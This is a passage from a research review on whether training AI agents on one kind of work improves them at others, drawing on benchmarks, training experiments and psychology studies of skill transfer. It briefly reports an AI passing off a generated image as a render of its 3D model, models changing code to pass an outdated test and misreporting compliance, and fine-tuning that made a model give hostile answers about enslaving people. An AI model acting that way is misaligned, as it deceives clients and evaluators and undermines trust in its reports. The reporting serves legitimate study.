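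Much of the Toolathlon gain came from greater reliability. Of the 108 tasks, the model solved 19 in all three runs, up from 10, while it solved 38 at least once, up from 32. Mehta and colleagues say that the gains were broadest on tasks structured like Corecraft's, but readers can't check this because only the trained model's scores are broken down by category. They also credit the gains to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train a model on a worse environment for comparison.

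In the third experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on the 1,700 programming tasks described earlier, and its scores rose on all six outside tests.

| Test | Before | After | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 35 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 13 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 7 |
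| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 5 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long projects) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 4 |

This is statistically the strongest of the three. Some of the individual gains could be due to chance, but the improvement across all the tests almost certainly isn't. Four of the tests came out after Surge AI collected the training tasks. On two tests, the model also worked inside agent software it had never used in training.

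But all six test programming or command-line work. Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, security and media, but the agent still does them all by typing commands. The experiment therefore shows that training on programming carries over to harder and longer programming jobs with unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't test whether that training would help with law or accounting.

The two results on SWE-Bench Pro can't be compared fairly, because the models were different and started 40 points apart. Training on 363 office tasks raised one model's score by 5.8 points, and training on 1,700 programming tasks raised the other's by 4.7. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on office work and one on the same amount of programming. Ritchie and colleagues say they didn't do this.

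### Software practice tested on other work

Direct tests of transfer from software to other work are scarce. The closest is an experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (a different group from the Cheng and colleagues of the previous section) in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026). They gave models a basic virtual computer with a terminal, files and the ability to run code, and asked them to use it for tasks outside programming. They also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one on software engineering, another on mathematics, and a third on answering questions about documents stored as files on the computer. The table gives each copy's scores when it could use the computer.

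| Test | Untrained | After software | After mathematics | After document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5% | 36.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Physics | 25.6% | 21.2% | 31.4% | 30.3% |
| Chemistry | 49.3% | 47.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Biomedicine | 9.4% | 9.2% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| Long documents | 10.5% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Following instructions | 29.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Software engineering | 11.2% | 17.4% | 15.2% | 12.8% |

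Practice on software tasks improved the software engineering score by 6.2 points. Of the other six scores, two rose and four fell, for an average change of only 0.2 points. Practice on document tasks raised the same six scores by 10 points on average. Cheng and colleagues conclude that every kind of practice generalised to some degree, but the software result gives that conclusion little support.

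Most of the gains in the other columns seem to come from learning to use the computer. The untrained model was worse at mathematics with a computer (32.5%) than without one (46.0%), because it spent many steps achieving little. After training on the document tasks, it scored 53.3% with the computer and 51.0% without. The copy trained on software had also practised on a computer, but it scored 36.5% with one and 47.5% without, so it had apparently learned to use the computer only for software.

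Much more programming practice might have a different effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model specialised for programming, did better with the computer than without it on five of the six non-software tests, with no further training, and its mathematics score rose from 26.0% to 41.5%. The two models differ in size as well as specialisation, so this is only weak evidence that the practice helped. The experiment is also limited because its tests are mostly exam questions, and nobody trained an agent on software and then gave it bookkeeping or legal work.

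### When training makes an agent worse elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that practice in one environment usually damages performance in others. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the rest:

- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a request;
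- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck;
- ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text;
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with similar actions to ALFWorld but longer and harder tasks.

They repeated this starting from two versions of the model. Of the 18 scores in environments the model hadn't trained in, 16 fell and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. The table shows the results for the version that could do some of the tasks in all four environments. The last column averages the changes in the other three environments.

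| Training environment | Text per step (characters) | Steps per attempt | Change in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 points | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 points | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 points | −6.7 points |

Liu and colleagues think two properties of a training environment predict how well a model keeps its abilities elsewhere: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how much planning the tasks need, which they estimate from the number of steps per attempt. Training on ALFWorld, which gives the agent little to read, and WebShop, which needs little planning, reduced performance elsewhere the most. Realism seemed not to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, reduced it less than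 training on ALFWorld's realistic household chores. Similarity between environments did not help much either. SciWorld is the environment most like ALFWorld, but a model trained on ALFWorld did worse on SciWorld than models trained on Sokoban or WebShop.

But with only four environments, some pair of properties would probably fit almost any ranking. The planning measure also partly reflects failure, because a failed attempt counts as the maximum of 50 steps. A simpler explanation that fits the table is that a model loses more elsewhere when it learns more from training. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, which was still smaller than the loss from training on ALFWorld. So both the environment and the amount of training seem to matter.

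They also tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in about half of its attempts. An agent doing household chores might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the combined scores in other environments by 6% to 33%. (The paper reports up to 42.5%, but applying its formula to its own scores gives 30% for that case.) Even so, 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before training, so the extra text mostly made the training less harmful.

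Letting the model write out its reasoning also protected its other abilities in most cases. In the most extreme case, a model trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop when it reasoned before acting and 1.0% when it didn't. Fine-tuning beforehand protected the abilities its examples covered but made the model more likely to lose others.

These losses are hard to reconcile with Surge AI's gains, but the training was very different. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 attempts in one narrow environment. The office experiment used a model with 122 billion parameters, about 2,900 attempts and 27 categories of task. It also trained only a small set of added weights, partly because earlier work had found that this preserves more of a model's existing knowledge. When Mehta and colleagues continued training on the same 363 tasks for a second and third pass,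 performance stopped improving and then got worse. An agent may get better at other jobs after a moderate amount of varied training and worse after a lot of narrow training, but no study has varied the amount and the variety separately.

### Working habits and domain knowledge

The office tasks can't have taught the model how particular programming projects work, so something else must explain its gains on SWE-Bench Pro. Ritchie and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models' attempts at the same tasks. They say the trained model was better at choosing the right immediate goal, collecting the information it needed, keeping to earlier requirements and checking its work.

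One office task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits. The untrained model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, flagged them as strange and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. Another task was to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses. The untrained model flagged a first-year statistics course as breaking the rule, but later added it while fixing an overloaded term, then reported that every course complied.

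Similar mistakes appeared in programming. The untrained model wrote part of a program correctly, then changed it to pass an outdated test that expected the old behaviour. In a task that involved moving some functions, it checked that the functions existed but didn't look for code that still called the old ones. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

Across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model also reread less of what it had already seen and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416.

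The programming experiment produced similar changes in Kimi K2.7 Code. Before training, its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task, it built nearly everything in the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137. On a task about simulating physical equations, the trained model invented a problem with a known solution and used it to check its program. The training had included no tasks about such equations. Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" carried over from the training.

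This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for evidence mostly in cases that would favour it. They read pairs of attempts in which the untrained model had failed and the trained one had succeeded, so the trained model was bound to look more careful. The papers don't analyse the 35 or so programming tasks that the trained model could no longer solve, which would be a better test. They also don't show that running more tests caused the higher scores. Ritchie and colleagues accept that persistence or better instruction-following could explain some of the gain.

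Good working habits only help a model that already knows enough to use them. An agent that always checks its invoices against the bank statement will catch missing payments in any firm, but it won't notice a wrong tax code unless it knows the tax rules, which it would still need examples to learn. The three Surge AI experiments are evidence that skills transfer, but they don't show that an agent needs less data to learn a new job, because none of them measured how many examples that takes.

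Leading models may still have room to improve their habits. When Corecraft's developers asked GPT-5.2 for all of a product's orders in November, its search tool returned ten results, the most it could return at once. The model treated these as the full list, although they went back only to 18 November.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to think that dispositions spread more easily than skills. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave people. A model trained on examples in which the user wanted insecure code for a security class didn't give such answers. The code was equally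 insecure in both sets of examples, so the first model must have responded to what its examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Training on a few thousand programming examples can apparently change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations, but it is unlikely to teach the model medicine. A disposition such as carelessness or malice can affect any task, and the model has already learned to recognise both during pretraining. A skill that depends on particular facts does not transfer in this way.

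The comparison with working habits is only approximate. Betley and colleagues trained their model to copy examples, which can change a model more broadly than reinforcement learning does, as with the resignation email in the previous section. The office experiment also began with copying, which may be part of why its effects spread. But no one has trained one model on both a skill and a disposition and measured how far each generalises.

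### Will more varied tasks bring generalisation?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects reinforcement learning to generalise once developers train on a wide enough range of tasks. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he compared it with the early history of pretraining. Models generalised poorly when trained on narrow collections of text, and this changed around the time of GPT-2, when developers began to use text from across the web. He sees a similar broadening in reinforcement learning, which started with mathematics and code and is now spreading to other tasks.

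Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, finds this analogy weak. He says that Patel repeatedly challenged Amodei on whether reinforcement learning generalises, and that Amodei returned to the analogy in every answer. Reed cites the startup Mechanize, which says that one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. He argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now, and he has seen no compelling evidence that they have.

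Reed published his essay in May 2026, before the office and programming experiments came out. Those experiments meet part of his challenge, because agents improved at work they hadn't practised. But the gains are small, and the office-trained model still failed almost three-quarters of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. The experiments show nothing comparable to GPT-2's successors, which learned to translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each.

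If breadth is what matters, as Amodei's analogy suggests, a thousand attempts spread over many kinds of work should help an agent with an unfamiliar job more than a thousand attempts at one kind. Researchers could test this prediction, but existing results only weakly support it. Training in a single simulated environment damaged Meta's small model, while training on 27 categories of office work helped Alibaba's larger one. Corecraft is a partial counterexample, because all of its tasks came from one simulated company and the model still improved on Toolathlon. But those tasks ranged from simple lookups to long workflows, which may have been varied enough.

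The two kinds of breadth differ in cost. Developers who wanted broad text could use the web, which already existed, but somebody has to build each environment. At Mechanize's rate, 10,000 environments would take roughly 200 engineer-years. AI companies could afford that at their current spending on data, so the expense alone doesn't defeat Amodei's argument. Nobody knows how many environments generalisation needs, but if it needs millions, the expense would become a serious problem.

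Reed also doubts that text about a job teaches a model to do it. There is plenty of strategy advice online for the board game Dominion, for example, but he says Anthropic's Claude writes convincingly about the game and isn't very good at it. This is a reason to be cautious about how far pretraining generalised. It could also support Amodei, because a model that has read the advice but never played may need only some practice to use it, as seemed to be the case with competition mathematics.

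Reed and Patel both see AI companies' continued purchases of specialised environments as a sign that the companies don't expect much generalisation. That inference is weak, because a company that shared Amodei's view would buy the same environments to broaden its training.

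## Do models that are strong at software do equally well at other jobs?

Outsiders can test finished commercial models on programming, law, design and many other kinds of work, though they can't run controlled training experiments on them. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The correlation is only slightly higher for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two programming tests (0.79), than for two of different types (0.68).

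### One general factor

Researchers measure this agreement with factor analysis, a standard method in research on human intelligence, or with the closely related principal component analysis. Both look for one underlying score per model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. If every pair among $k$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first principal component accounts for a share

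$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the variation. Six tests with correlations of 0.78, for example, give 82%.

Published figures range from about half to just over 80%. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyses the benchmarks behind Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The share is almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models in six fields of creative work.

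Some of the remaining variation is more than noise. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* finds up to three factors larger than random data would produce. Epoch finds a second component that is borderline significant. Models that score high on it are better at working as agents, and worse at visual tests and advanced mathematics, than their general level predicts. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Epoch takes the pattern as slight evidence that Anthropic's concentration on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

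The general factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across many languages, found that a model strong on one test of language understanding tended to be strong on another. Strength in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and coreference (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to) didn't go together in the same way. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a similar conflict between two 2023 analyses, one of which found three factors and the other only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities.

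A large general factor wouldn't mean that models are equally good at everything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Suppose every model were very bad at bookkeeping, but the models that were better at programming were slightly less bad at it. Programming and bookkeeping ability would still correlate strongly.

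### Correlation without transfer

Epoch describes two situations that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability, which would produce much the same benchmark scores.

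Models' scores on two jobs can be strongly correlated even when practice at one doesn't improve the other. Suppose each doubling of practice at a job adds 10 points to a model's score for that job and nothing to its score for any other. If a developer releases four models and buys more practice data for both jobs each time, both scores will rise with each release.

| Invented model | Programming tasks practised | Accounting tasks practised | Programming score | Accounting score |
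|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 250 | 40% | 20% |
| B | 2,000 | 500 | 50% | 30% |
| C | 4,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 40% |
| D | 8,000 | 2,000 | 70% | 50% |

The two scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all of the variation. Someone who saw only the scores would notice that accounting is always 20 points below programming and expect a model that scores 80% in programming to score 60% in accounting. But if the developer builds that model with 16,000 programming tasks and only 250 accounting tasks, it will score 20% in accounting, the same as model A.

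Model size can have the same effect even if nobody buys specialised data. Larger models learn more from each document, whether it contains code or tax law, so they can improve at both without either subject helping the other. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be high when the models tested have a wide range of release dates. One of its datasets runs from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher on almost any test.

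Developers try to improve many skills at once. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. That lead could come from one underlying ability or from separate work on each skill.

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that their developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the scores correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a given model. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that practice at other tasks had helped, since larger models might be better at the unusual task anyway.

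### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, meaning the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here is how long the task takes a human professional. METR fits a curve of roughly this form, where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

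$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}.$$

METR's original figures covered only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Software, competition mathematics and science questions had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. With METR's typical $\beta$ of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon succeeds at a 100-minute task half the time, while a model with a horizon 50 times shorter (2 minutes) succeeds about 3% of the time.

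METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other domains but improving at a similar rate. The developers of the main benchmark, OSWorld, had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the gap may not have reflected a lack of knowledge about office work. Models have since become much better at OSWorld's tasks, most of which take a person about two minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of the original benchmark.

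On its page tracking new models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still relies on the 2025 comparison. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The 2025 figures are rough, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score and lack good data on how long the tasks take people. The figures also leave out most kinds of work. METR's examples are management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

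### Testing models on professional work

Several newer benchmarks use work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations and is based on work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and jewellery designs. *OSWorld 2.0* replaces the short computer tasks of the original with 108 longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several applications. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval and Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

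| Benchmark | Human time per task | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | Experts judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours (mean) | A model checks the answer against a rubric | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours (mean) | A reasonable client would accept the work in place of the professional's | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
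| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | The agent completes the whole workflow | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) |

These scores can't rank the jobs by difficulty, because each benchmark has its own pass mark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0 with credit for partly finished workflows, almost three times its score when only complete workflows counted. APEX-Agents uses tasks that its developers revised to make them harder for models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and the Remote Labor Index (4%).

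Models score highest on **GDPval**. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, CoinGeek reported that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert in 47% of tasks and GPT-5 in 38.8%. Within five months, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). But the tasks are well defined. Each one either includes all the files the model needs or relies on public information it can look up, and none requires asking the client for clarification.

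GDPval's averages hide any differences between occupations, and it has too few tasks per occupation to measure those differences well. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. If a model scores 74% on 30 tasks, its true success rate could easily be 16 points higher or lower. OpenAI's launch comparison used 220 tasks, or only five per occupation, which widens the margin to about 38 points. A ranking of all 44 occupations on that set would depend a lot on chance.

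Scores on the **Remote Labor Index** have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer results from Scale Labs, the research group at Scale AI that runs the evaluations, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240.

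Part of this rise comes from a better setup for the agents. Brand and Burnham say the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because it costs more to run.

The index deliberately covers work outside typical programming. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it, and most projects include visual or audio material. The low scores therefore partly reflect current models' weakness with images and 3D objects, and are weaker evidence about how models perform at bookkeeping or legal research.

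Scale Labs also tests models on software, so we can compare a model's software score with its scores on other jobs. Claude Fable 5.1 has one of the widest spreads among its scores.

| Scale Labs test | Work | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Long programming tasks in public projects | 99.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard | Harder tasks of the same type | 92.2 |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 87.2 |
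| SWE Atlas, test writing | Writing tests for programs | 67.0 |
| SWE Atlas, codebase questions | Explaining how existing code works | 60.0 |
| SWE Atlas, refactoring | Restructuring code without changing what it does | 56.7 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9 |

The gap between 99.1 and 17.9 is large, but scores within software alone range from 57 to 99. "Strong at software" therefore needs the same care as "sample-efficient". The model appears to have mastered programming if judged only by SWE-Bench Pro, but not if judged only by refactoring. Different pass marks probably explain some of this spread.

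### Coding models outside coding

A cleaner comparison would give a copy of a general model extra programming training, then test both versions on other work, such as law or design. If programming skills carried over, the specialised copy would do better. Such results are hard to find for leading models. The earlier comparison involving Qwen3-Coder came close, but its two models also differed in size.

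A specialised coding model did almost as well as leading general models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of workflows from many professions. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, Composer 2.5, a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, completed 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Claude Fable 5. This suggests that a model can specialise in programming and still be competitive at other work. It doesn't show that the programming practice helped, because there is no score for the same model without that practice. Each model also ran in different agent software, which may have affected the scores.

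GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are level at programming, with both scoring 62 on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. On the Remote Labor Index, Astra completed 50 projects and Fable 5.1 completed 43, a difference that could easily be chance. The leading models are also close together on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the newer edition of that benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and Astra passed 42.6%, a spread of only four tasks.

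Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is an exception to the pattern. It scored 54 on the Coding Agent Index, eight points below Astra and Fable 5.1, but it leads Scale Labs' tests of professional reasoning in both law and finance. A model can therefore lead a professional benchmark without leading in software. Scale Labs may not have given those tests to all of Muse Spark's rivals, so the results don't prove that models that are better at coding are worse at law.

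None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on programming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts still disagree on whether recent gains will generalise beyond mathematics and programming. Jobs for which developers have little data would be a good test, but companies don't publish what data they have bought. A low score might therefore mean that a developer has no data for a job, or that it bought plenty and the model still failed to learn.

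### What does the unevenness follow?

Data coverage seems to fit the scores better than the other possible explanations, though only modestly. GDPval and OSWorld 2.0 help to distinguish data coverage from ease of checking. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which are common on the web, but a program can't reliably grade the results, so OpenAI relies on human experts. Models score high on GDPval, whereas they should do badly if ease of checking were decisive.

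OSWorld 2.0 is nearly the reverse. Programs can check most of the outcome, and another model's judgments make up only 11.53% of the total score. But complete examples of its workflows are rarely public, because they often involve sensitive data or a company's own tools. The benchmark's developers found mostly introductory tutorials and discussions of isolated problems. Models do badly on it, as the coverage explanation predicts, but nobody has measured the coverage directly, and OSWorld 2.0's stricter pass mark accounts for some of the difference.

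How easily work can be checked also matters, partly because RLVR can create coverage wherever a program can grade the work. METR expects real work to be harder than benchmarks because benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

Automated grading can fail badly on design work, as the Center for AI Safety found when it tried to automate its own. It built a judge from an AI agent and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For one floor plan, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator, which it passed off as a render of that 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file and inspect it to spot the fake. Using such a judge to train a model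 would teach the model to produce convincing fakes.

The length of a job alone is a poor guide to whether models can do it, and the kind of work has some effect of its own. Agents complete almost none of the longest workflows on OSWorld 2.0, but on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects take people longer, and may even rise slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which skilled people do quickly.

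The failures on OSWorld 2.0 suggest a more specific problem than task length. The agents could write code and operate the applications, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. In the Surge AI experiments, checking was one of the habits that seemed to carry over between kinds of work. But if it carried over freely, a model as good at programming as Claude Opus 4.8 should have checked its expense claims more often.

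GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may also understate how uneven models are, because they leave out much of the work that depends on other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, and GDPval gives all of the client's requirements in one set of instructions. Other benchmarks test parts of this work. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user whom the agent can question, and HiL-Bench, from Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3 on HiL-Bench, well below the best scores on programming benchmarks.

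## How far do human skills carry over from one job to another?

Claude Opus 4.8 programs well but skips checks when it files an expense claim. People's skills are uneven too. Psychologists have studied since 1901 how far practice at one task improves performance at others, and they have found that skills carry over mostly to closely related tasks. Even so, an ordinary person can learn a very wide range of jobs.

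### Shared elements

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying Latin or geometry strengthened attention and reasoning in general. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested this kind of belief on six people. In one experiment, people made one to two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Before and after this practice, they estimated other areas without learning the answers. All but one improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on shapes like the practice rectangles, and some didn't improve on the test areas at all. In the third paper of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on marking other kinds of words.

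Even estimating neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. With about ten guesses at each size, chance will produce some such gaps. Woodworth and Thorndike calculated that chance couldn't explain all of them in four of the six sets of results they checked.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use it to judge the area of a triangle. Someone who has noticed that they usually guess too low can correct for this with any shape. The second example resembles the habit of checking one's work, which seemed to carry over from office tasks to programming in the Surge AI experiments.

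Woodworth and Thorndike's experiments measured only whether practising one task made people better at another. They pointed out that practice might fail to improve a second ability and still help someone improve at it faster. That person would need less practice to learn the second ability, which is a saving in data, but the experiments couldn't detect it. Most later studies can't detect it either.

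The overlap between two tasks is hard to measure on a single scale. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) distinguishes nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what carries over: the kind of skill (a fixed routine or a general principle), the kind of improvement (in speed, accuracy or approach), and the demands on memory. A bookkeeper told to compare two records has less to remember than one who has to realise that a comparison would help. The other six concern context. The table applies them to someone who learned in a course to check invoices against a bank statement.

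| Context | Nearer transfer | Farther transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another firm's accounts | A hospital's stock of medicines |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | A warehouse |
| Time | The next day | Five years later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | Paid work |
| Social setting | Working alone again | Working in a team |
| Modality | Written records again | Counting boxes by hand |

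Studies of far transfer differ on so many dimensions that Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size. AI studies have the same problem. For example, Surge AI tested whether office training carries over to programming. The two are far apart in knowledge domain but close in modality, since the agent reads text and calls tools in both.

### Chess, music and working memory

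Psychologists have kept estimating average effects anyway, usually with a measure called Hedges' *g*:

$$g=\frac{\text{gain of trained group}-\text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation before training}}\times\left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of participants, and the last factor is a minor correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of the control group, and a $g$ of 0.1 means they score higher than 54%.

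The type of control group matters a lot. People who spend weeks on a training programme may expect to do better and try harder on the final test, while people who did nothing don't have that expectation. An *active* control group removes most of this difference by spending the same period on some other demanding activity.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined ten meta-analyses of far transfer. Four of them covered training of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The studies had almost 22,000 participants in total. The table gives some of the average effects.

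| Training and what the tests measured | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory: other abilities, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory: other abilities, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Music: other abilities, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess: other abilities, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
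| Far transfer, all ten meta-analyses | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Under the stricter comparisons, training still produces near transfer but not far transfer. Sala and colleagues also found that chance could explain all the differences in far transfer between training programmes, so there is no sign that any of them produces it. In a later review, *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala reach the same conclusion and accuse the field of unrealistic optimism.

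The figure of exactly zero is partly due to how Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias. When their first test for that bias found no evidence of an effect, they generally used the estimate closest to zero. Only three of the chess studies had active controls. But the uncorrected average with active controls is already just 0.04, so a different rule would hardly have changed the conclusion.

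Researchers still disagree about whether learning music improves other skills. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to Sala and Gobet's later meta-analysis, argues that they left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the active control groups. Its reanalysis of the same data found a statistically significant benefit. The disagreement is partly over which tests count as near transfer, the problem Barnett and Ceci warned about.

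The results for working memory fit the theory of shared elements well. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found that children improved on tests in proportion to how closely the tests resembled the training. Sala and colleagues suspect that even these gains come from getting better at a type of task rather than from a larger working memory. If working memory had grown, reasoning should have improved too, since the two are highly correlated. Detterman (1993) had already argued that people rarely transfer what they learn from one situation to another.

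Chess and memory exercises, however, are poor proxies for a job because they are narrow and most of the training programmes lasted only weeks or months. Programming is a closer comparison.

### Learning to program

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) reports much larger average effects. The meta-analysis covers 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren. About half learned to program, for an average of 25 hours, and the rest were in control groups.

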